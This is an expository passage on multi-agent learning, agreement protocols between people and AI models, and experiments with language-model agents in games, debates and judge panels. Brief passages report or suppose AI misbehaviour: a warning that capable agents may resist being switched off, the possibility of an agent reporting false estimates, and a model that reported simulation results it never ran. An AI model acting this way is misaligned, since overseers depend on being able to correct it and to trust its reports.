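The most common learning methods do not search in this way, and *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that we should not generally expect them to reach the usual equilibria of games in which the situation changes. It proves that two standard designs approach a weaker form of correlated equilibrium, in which an agent cannot gain by changing its current action after it sees the situation but before it learns which part it has drawn. Once it knows its part, it could still gain by responding to it.

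### Learners that compare payoffs with their own past

Finding out whether a policy is close to the best takes a lot of measurement. An agent can more easily compare its latest payoff with what it is used to. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, designed a learner that observes only its own payoffs, with small random errors. It keeps a probability for each action and an aspiration level, which is a slow-moving average of past payoffs. Each round has three steps:

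1. The agent picks an action using its probabilities or, very rarely, completely at random.
2. It raises that action's probability *x* by *s* · *φ* · (1 − *x*), where *s* is a small step size. If the payoff reaches the aspiration level, *φ* equals the payoff. Otherwise *φ* is smaller, though never below a positive minimum *h*.
3. It moves the aspiration level slightly towards the payoff.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions, a step size of 0.1 and a payoff of 3. If its aspiration level is 2, the chosen action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.65. If its aspiration level is 4 and it subtracts twice the shortfall, *φ* is only 1 and the probability rises to 0.55. The agent then commits more slowly to a disappointing action and has more time to try others.

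Chasparis's result covers weakly acyclic games with positive payoffs. In a weakly acyclic game, players can get from any joint action to a pure Nash equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises, by changing their actions one at a time, with each change benefiting the player who makes it. Chicken is weakly acyclic, but matching pennies is not. If the steps and errors are small and random choices are rare, then in the long run the agents spend almost all their time in pure Nash equilibria. Unlike agents using earlier aspiration methods, they don't need coordinated pauses to cope with noisy payoffs.

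These agents may also reach a better equilibrium. A companion paper, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025), gives the example of the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer.

| | Bob: stag | Bob: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: stag** | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann: hare** | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |

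Learners without an aspiration level, for which *φ* always equals the payoff, may end up hunting hares, because they abandon stags far more easily than hares. If both hunt stags and Ann tries hare by chance, her payoff of 3 raises her probability of hunting hare from 0 to 0.3, with a step size of 0.1. If she repeats it, the probability rises to 0.51. The chance that she keeps repeating it until it becomes a habit is about 4 per cent. If both hunt hares and she tries stag, her payoff is only 1, and the chance that stag becomes a habit in the same way is about one in 800,000.

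With aspiration levels, both experiments are disappointing. If the agents mark down disappointing payoffs heavily enough, *φ* falls to *h* in both cases and the two equilibria are equally hard to leave. When one agent hunts stags and the other hares, a switch to stag is then more likely to become a habit than a switch to hare, because it pays 5 instead of 4. This favours stags in the long run. But with *h* at 0.5, a disappointing experiment becomes a habit less than once in a trillion times, so agents that started with hares could keep hunting them for longer than any practical application would last.

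### Language models that infer a strategy

Language models can use what they already know about games and opponents, so they might need far less trial and error. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) considers agents that play the same game indefinitely and see all past actions. Each agent tries to infer the other's strategy, a rule for what to do after any history of play, such as "cooperate, but defect for three rounds after being exploited".

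Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs about the other agent's strategy by Bayes' rule and its own play eventually gets arbitrarily close to a best response to those beliefs. The second condition has to hold only along the path that play actually takes. Kang chose this condition because language models answer partly at random and do not reliably maximise expected payoff.

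In Kang's model, an agent draws one strategy at random from its posterior and plays a best response to it, as if it were certain. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from ignoring the other possibilities is at most the probability that two separate draws would differ. An agent that gives one strategy probability 0.9 and another 0.1 loses at most 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01, this bound falls to about 0.02, so the random draw matters less as the agent learns.

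For this kind of agent, the main result requires three further assumptions:

- The other player's true strategy is on the agent's finite list of possibilities and has a positive prior probability.
- Play eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for different planning from the true one.
- The game does not belong to a class that includes rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, where being predictable is costly for every player.

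Kang proves that, with probability 1, the agents' play eventually gets and stays arbitrarily close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof extends a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about players who always choose exact best responses. Once each agent predicts the other accurately, responding almost optimally to its prediction means responding almost optimally to the other's actual play.

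No player in this proof has to believe that another player is rational. The first assumption replaces that belief, and it is demanding because the other player is also learning. Kang points out that even an agent that keeps revising its beliefs follows one fixed rule from histories to actions. But that rule has to be on the other agent's list, and it could be very complicated.

### What happened in five repeated games

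Kang tested the theory with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games that included the prisoner's dilemma and a game about sales promotions. Kang ran each game 20 times with each of three methods, and each run lasted at least 200 rounds. In the first method, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the other player's next action and then responded. In the third, it picked the other player's likely strategy from a list, and a program simulated possible replies and chose the best. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium, as a range across the five games.

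| | Choose directly | Predict the next action | Infer a strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action, payoffs known | 0% in one game, 100% in four | 100% | 100% |
| A particular cooperative pattern, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium action, payoffs learned | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| A particular cooperative pattern, payoffs learned | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

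The rows for "any equilibrium action" use a lenient criterion, because they count both mutual defection and mutual cooperation as success in the prisoner's dilemma. The second row fits well with Kang's proof that agents that look only one round ahead can be expected to reach an equilibrium of the single round, but not cooperation that depends on future rewards.

However, the agents did not have to discover the target pattern in the cooperative tests, because the prompt described it and encouraged each agent to expect the other to follow it. Kang therefore treats these results as evidence that the agents can carry out a pattern when they start with favourable beliefs. Similarly, in the guessing-game tests, several models reasoned well once the prompt stated how deeply their opponents reasoned.

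The success is also hard to credit to the model's own reasoning, since a separate program did the planning. The experiment is good evidence that adding such a program helps, but weaker evidence of what a language model would do without one or against a different model.

### Do language models update by Bayes' rule?

Kang cites research in which language models behave like Bayesian learners in simple, stable settings. Direct tests show that this behavior depends heavily on whether the model can reason before answering.

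In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models trained only to predict text, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. For example, they measured the probabilities a model assigned to a speaker's favourite author being Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, before and after the speaker mentioned a liking for "social observers". By Bayes' rule, the odds of Austen over Shakespeare should be multiplied by the probability of that remark from an Austen fan divided by its probability from a Shakespeare fan. The researchers took both probabilities of the remark from the model itself, so they were testing its consistency rather than its knowledge of literature.

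The correlation between the models' actual updates and the correct ones rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. But every model changed its probabilities too little. If a remark is four times as likely from an Austen fan, the odds on Austen should quadruple, but at the largest Qwen model's average rate they would only about double. The correlation doesn't capture this shortfall, because it could still be 1 for a model that always moved half as far as it should.

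More recent models do much better if they can reason. Filbry, Melo and Gal tested models in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), using fictional worlds with eight classes of protein so that the models could not answer from memory. The prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed to interpret an experiment. The model chose up to six experiments and reported its posterior after each.

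Without reasoning, all five models were soon far from the correct posterior. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning on, the three models that supported it were almost exact, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, no formula gives the posterior, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly proposed a simulation but then reported results without running it. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and identified proteins as successfully as the exact method.

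Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's probabilities often contradict each other across separate conversations. This happened in over half the scenarios for most of the models and rules of probability they tested. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in only 10 per cent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30. An agent that starts a new conversation for every move should therefore keep a written record of its beliefs, as Filbry and colleagues recommend.

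For a reasoning model that can run code, Bayesian updating is now probably the least doubtful of Kang's assumptions. But the protein tests supplied the possible answers and the probabilities, and an agent in a new game has to come up with both. Bayes' rule cannot correct a list of possible answers that omits the right one. For example, if Ann considers only that Bob always cooperates or always defects, but he alternates, two rounds rule out both possibilities.

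### Agents that aim for a target

Imran and colleagues warn that better updating also carries risks, because an agent with accurate beliefs and coherent preferences behaves much like a maximiser of expected utility. If its goals conflict with ours, it may bring about outcomes we dislike and resist being switched off. One response is to design AI agents that bring some quantity to a chosen level, called their aspiration, without trying to exceed it.

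Meeting a target on average is straightforward for a single agent that knows what its actions lead to. If one action brings 2 on average, another brings 10 and the target is 6, the agent can choose each half the time. It can meet any target between its worst and best options in the same way. In a task with several steps, it can aim at each step for whatever is still missing, if the remaining steps can supply it.

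Other agents complicate this because they have their own targets. Suppose Ann and Bob play matching pennies and each aims to win 60 per cent of the time. If Ann shows heads with probability 0.7, Bob wins 70 per cent of the time with tails and 30 per cent with heads, so he reaches his target by showing tails three times in four. But Ann then wins only 40 per cent of the time and has to change her strategy. Their chances of winning add up to 100 per cent, so they can't both reach 60, although each could do so against an opponent who never changed strategy.

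The agent's target also determines how it treats others. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation satisfies players who need a payoff of 2, but a player who needs 6 can get it only by defecting while the other cooperates and gets nothing.

Chasparis lists convergence results for several kinds of learner that use aspirations. Some reach a Nash equilibrium, and others reach an outcome that is efficient for the group. In Chasparis's own method, the aspiration level follows the agent's payoffs, and the agents usually end up playing best responses to each other. The aspirations help the agents search but do not make them settle for a payoff that is merely good enough. The satisfaction games played by radio users are closer to the safety proposal because the required level stays fixed. Even in these games, the simplest learning rule can fail.

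## A person and an AI model exchanging predictions: agreement without full Bayesian rationality

Suppose a doctor and an AI model each estimate the chance that a patient has a disease. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can see how this patient reacts to touch. If both were Bayesians with a common prior, they could take turns announcing their estimates, as the forecasters did in the nine-state exchange, and would eventually agree. But real cases involve far more than nine states, so the exchange might take too long to finish, and neither is a perfect Bayesian.

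### How many messages agreement takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005) found that agreement does not require a very long conversation, though he had expected length to be a serious obstacle. He proved that two Bayesians with a common prior come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. They need at most 64 messages to come within 0.25 with a probability of 75 per cent, and at most 2,000 to come within 0.1 with a probability of 95 per cent.

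The proof follows the average square of the latest estimate, where the average runs over all the states, weighted by the prior. Suppose Ann says 0.5 and Bob's private information will lead him to answer either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. His answer equals hers on average, as it must among Bayesians with a common prior. But the square of her estimate is 0.25, while the squares of his average (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29. The increase of 0.04 is the square of the gap between them. In general,

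average of (Bob's estimate)² − average of (Ann's estimate)² = average of (the gap)².

As long as the gap is larger than ε with probability more than δ, each message therefore raises the average square by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average square is at most 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

The messages can also be very short. Ann only has to say whether her estimate is well above, well below or close to the estimate of a listener who has heard only the conversation. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), but with a much larger constant.

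Calculating the estimates is harder. Aaronson showed that agents with limited computing power can imitate this kind of conversation well enough that nobody could distinguish them from true Bayesians. But the computation required grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already 262,144 when δ and ε are both one quarter.

The guarantee also depends on the prior. The value 1 − δ is the probability that Ann and Bob themselves assign to reaching agreement. If their prior is badly wrong, they may agree on a bad estimate or fail to agree. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists questions that Aaronson's result leaves open, including when the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

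### Calibration instead of a shared prior

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace the common prior and Bayesian updating with a condition that the parties can check against what actually happens. The doctor and the model now deal with a long series of patients, and each case goes as follows:

1. The model gives a probability that the patient has the disease.
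2. The doctor, who has seen the model's number, gives her own.
3. If the two numbers differ by less than ε, the conversation ends. Otherwise the model gives a revised number, the doctor replies, and so on.
4. Once they agree, both find out whether the patient had the disease, and the next case begins.

Both must be "conversation-calibrated". Take all the cases in which the doctor said 60 per cent in the second round after the model had said 30. In 60 per cent of those cases, the patient must turn out to have the disease. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, in every round, and for the model's replies to the doctor. If *p* is the speaker's latest prediction and *y* is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the rest, the condition is

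Σ (*p* − *y*) = 0,

where the sum runs over the cases in which the speaker gave a particular number in a particular round, right after the other party gave a particular number.

A Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition, but someone who has never assigned probabilities to states of the world can meet it too. The condition is also much easier to meet because it doesn't depend on anything in the conversation before the other party's last remark.

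Suppose the model predicts 30 per cent for each of 100 patients, and the doctor answers 10 per cent for 60 of them and 60 per cent for the other 40.

| Doctor's answer | Patients | Patients with the disease | Model's average squared error | Doctor's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The doctor is more accurate than the model in both groups. The improvement is the square of the gap between their predictions, which is 0.2² = 0.04 in the first group and 0.3² = 0.09 in the second. If she had contradicted the model without good reason, she would not have been calibrated.

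Whenever a calibrated reply differs from the previous prediction by at least ε, the squared error therefore falls by at least ε² on average. If more than a fraction δ of the cases are unresolved, the average squared error over all cases falls by more than δε² in that round. This error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so after 1/(δε²) rounds at most a fraction δ of the cases remain unresolved. This is the same as Aaronson's bound, and the proofs are closely related because the squared error of calibrated predictions falls by exactly as much as their average square rises.

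The new proof also covers accuracy, which Aaronson's did not. On average, the final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones, and the guaranteed improvement grows with each round that many conversations reach. An individual conversation can still make the prediction worse.

Collina and colleagues give similar bounds for other kinds of conversation.

| What the parties exchange | Rounds until at most a share δ of cases remain unresolved |
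|---|---|
| One probability | 1/(δε²) |
| *d* numbers, such as probabilities for *d* diagnoses | *d*/(δε²) |
| Only a recommended action | 1/(δε) |
| One probability, among *n* parties | 2*n*/(δε²) |

When they exchange recommendations, the parties agree once each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the limit is 200 rounds for recommendations and 2,000 for probabilities.

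These bounds assume nearly perfect calibration, which takes many cases to achieve. For a single probability, Collina and colleagues guarantee agreement within 2/(δε²) rounds once the number of cases is of order 1/(δ³ε⁶). Aaronson had the same expression in an exponent, so this is an enormous improvement. But with δ and ε both at one quarter, the expression still comes to 262,144 patients, before any constant factor. A doctor who saw 25 patients every working day would need more than 40 years to see that many. This is a worst-case guarantee, and calibration may take far fewer cases in practice.

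The model's half of the condition is easy to meet, because Collina and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that makes any existing model approximately conversation-calibrated with any partner. The algorithm can't be applied to the doctor, and if she is stubborn or defers too readily, the guarantee fails.

The parties can also be calibrated without knowing much. If 30 per cent of all patients have the disease and both parties always predict 30 per cent, both are perfectly calibrated and agree immediately, but their predictions do not help identify which patients have the disease.

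### Agreement that leaves information behind

Two parties can agree without having pooled their information, as the two people who privately rolled dice did. Later work by Collina and others, cited in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), studies when agreement leads to the best decision that the parties' combined information allows. Shi and colleagues give an example in which reaching that decision depends on whether the parties exchange probabilities or recommendations.

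In a version with three fair coins, Ann sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. They want to know whether an event will happen. Its probability starts at 50 per cent, and the coins change it as follows:

- The first coin adds 20 percentage points if it lands heads and subtracts 20 if it lands tails.
- The second coin adds or subtracts 15 points, in the same direction as the first change if it lands heads and in the opposite direction if it lands tails.
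- The third coin adds or subtracts 10 points, in the same direction as the second change if it lands heads and in the opposite direction if it lands tails.

Suppose the coins land heads, tails, heads. The true probability is 50 + 20 − 15 − 10 = 45 per cent, so the best prediction is that the event will not happen.

| Round | If they exchange probabilities | If they exchange yes or no |
|---|---|---|
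| Ann | 70% | yes |
| Bob | 55% | yes |
| Ann | 45% | yes |

Ann can infer from Bob's 55 per cent that the second coin landed tails, because he would have said 85 per cent if it had landed heads. If he says only "yes", she learns nothing about the coin, because he would have said it in either case. The two therefore agree on the wrong answer in every round. This happens for a quarter of the possible outcomes of the coin tosses. Exchanging recommendations may lead to agreement sooner, but partly because two people can make the same recommendation while their probabilities differ.

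Shi and colleagues then tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini on 30 small mazes, with ten attempts at each. Two agents each saw half of a maze's squares and took turns discussing the next move for four rounds. Stating probabilities worked no better than recommending a move for three of the models, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1 mini. But correcting the stated probabilities with a small neural network trained on 100 other mazes at least doubled every model's average success rate after four rounds.

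Part of this gain arose because the path ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal chances of down and right did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule, which suggests that it had learned more than the path's general direction.

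Having agents pass on their full responses instead of a few numbers did not help. The two models tested this way almost never solved a maze. GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85 per cent of the mazes when it could see all the squares, so its difficulty was in using the other agent's information.

### Alignment as agreement

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) uses agreement as a model of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with what people want. A group of *N* people and AI agents must, with high probability, come within ε of each other on *M* objectives, such as how well each of *M* tasks would turn out. They need not start with a common prior.

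The method has two stages. The agents first exchange estimates until their beliefs could have come from a common prior, then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's work. Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is of order

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²),

where *D* is the number of states in the largest task. For one person, one AI agent and one task, this is *D* + 1/(ε²δ²). The number of states now matters a great deal. If 50 yes-or-no facts describe a task, *D* is about 10¹⁵.

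The first stage of the proof has a gap, because it relies on the claim that as long as two agents disagree, some message must surprise one of them and so reveal information. This is true if they have a common prior, but not otherwise. Suppose Ann and an AI agent have no private information but have different priors, so that she gives an outcome probability 1/3 and the agent gives it 2/3. If they know each other's priors, each can predict everything the other will say, so the messages rule out no states and the two disagree forever. The theorem is therefore false as stated. It would need a further assumption, for example that the agents' combined information settles every question and that their messages reveal it.

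Nayebi also proves a lower bound. He argues that for some problems any method needs at least on the order of *MN*² log(1/ε) bits. In his example, each agent privately holds one number for each task, and everyone has to estimate the total. These agents share a prior, so the bound reflects the communication needed to pass on numbers, not any extra communication needed because priors differ. The bound also doesn't depend on *D*, so it doesn't show that agreement must be slow when there are many states.

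The factor *N*² also seems too high. The proof counts every pair of agents separately, but the agents could all send their numbers to one coordinator, who would send back the total. The number of bits exchanged would then grow roughly in proportion to *N*. The dependence on *M* is more convincing, because agents who must agree on many unrelated objectives have to discuss each of them. But for two agents, 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.01, even Nayebi's formula gives only about 27,000 bits, or a few kilobytes, before any constant factor. The amount of communication becomes a serious barrier only when the number of objectives or agents is astronomically large, which is the case Nayebi emphasises.

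Agreement also does not guarantee alignment. Nayebi treats cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as a special case of his framework. In that model, a robot receives the same reward as a person but does not initially know what the person values. Agreement about the reward comes close to alignment in this case because the model assumes that the robot will pursue it. Without that assumption, an AI agent could estimate perfectly how much people would dislike an outcome and still bring it about.

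The agent might also report false estimates, or the person might have adopted the agent's mistakes. Conversely, an AI agent can be useful and obedient without agreeing with the person it works for. It might expect a plan to go badly, tell the person so, and then carry it out as instructed.

### Debates between language models

In these theorems, each party treats the other's opinion as evidence. Language models in debates often fail to do this. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, held 60 debates on six policy questions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately gave its chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen also ran debates between copies of the same model.

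| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, after being told the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In 61.7 per cent of the debates between different models, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75 per cent chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong. Neither side had seen the other's latest speech when it gave its estimate, and two sides with different information can both have good reason to be optimistic in a particular debate. But only one side can win each debate, so calibrated estimates would average 50 per cent across both sides. An average of 83 per cent is clear evidence of overconfidence. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident,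 giving themselves a 65 per cent chance on average.

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles because, unlike policy debates, they have known correct answers. Each puzzle has four to nine characters. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The models, usually in teams of three, first proposed a role for every character, then discussed the characters one by one and could revise their answers after each discussion. A majority vote decided the team's answer, with GPT-5 breaking ties. The standard team was GPT-5 nano, Qwen Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers changed one feature of the debate at a time and used 100 puzzles for each version.

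The models' own reasoning ability and the diversity of the team mattered most. Changing the order of discussion or letting the models see each other's confidence scores helped little. Wu and colleagues also found that pressure from the majority discouraged models from correcting mistakes on their own. In Aaronson's setting, a lone dissenter's estimate would count as evidence like any other, but a model that gives in to the majority may remove a correct answer from the discussion.

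Models can also come to agree on questions that have no correct answer. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing personalities and had them discuss a choice between two options for ten rounds. They tested Ministral 3 14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B on up to 300 scenarios from each of five collections, and analysed the conversations that began in disagreement.

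Two numbers were enough to predict the share of pairs in agreement fairly well: the chance that a disagreeing pair agrees in the next round, and the chance that an agreeing pair splits. If these were 20 and 5 per cent and every pair started in disagreement, 20 per cent of pairs would agree after one round, 35 per cent after two and about 75 per cent after ten. These predictions missed the actual share by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a prediction that stayed the same in every round. They don't show whether the models have good reason to agree.

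Simhi and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise agreement from a model's internal activity. After a model switched to its partner's answer, its activity still differed from that of models that had agreed from the start, and the difference shrank over the next few turns. One interpretation is that models say they agree before they are fully persuaded. But the measure fluctuated so much within single conversations that the pattern appeared only in averages, and the classifier may be detecting something other than belief.

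### Why agreement between similar models is weak evidence

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are right almost 99 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are right 86 per cent of the time and both are wrong 6 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are right only about 93 per cent of the time, little better than one model alone.

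A standard formula extends this idea to larger groups. If *n* models are equally error-prone and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, their average error rate varies from question to question as much as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent models. For independent models, averaging divides the variance by *n*, but correlated errors multiply the result by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

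Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with the more than 99.9 per cent expected of independent models of the same accuracy. The majority vote was correct in 72.0 per cent of cases and the best single model in 71.8. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models read an ambiguous sentence differently from most people.

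Choosing models from different companies does not make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.56 and together counted as only 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

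The formula measures how much extra information the judges' agreement provides, not how accurate they are, so a low count does not mean that the judges are bad. Ten judges that Hossain and colleagues built from five smaller models, with two prompts each, counted as about 3.5 independent ones, but their majority vote was right on only about 60 per cent of 400 pairs of responses, counting ties as wrong. The three leading models reached 93 per cent.

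In Collina and colleagues' protocol, the doctor and the model learn what was wrong with each patient, so they can discover and correct an error they share. Models that only debate or vote don't get this feedback, so Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing the judges on a small set of questions with trusted answers to see how often they make the same mistakes.
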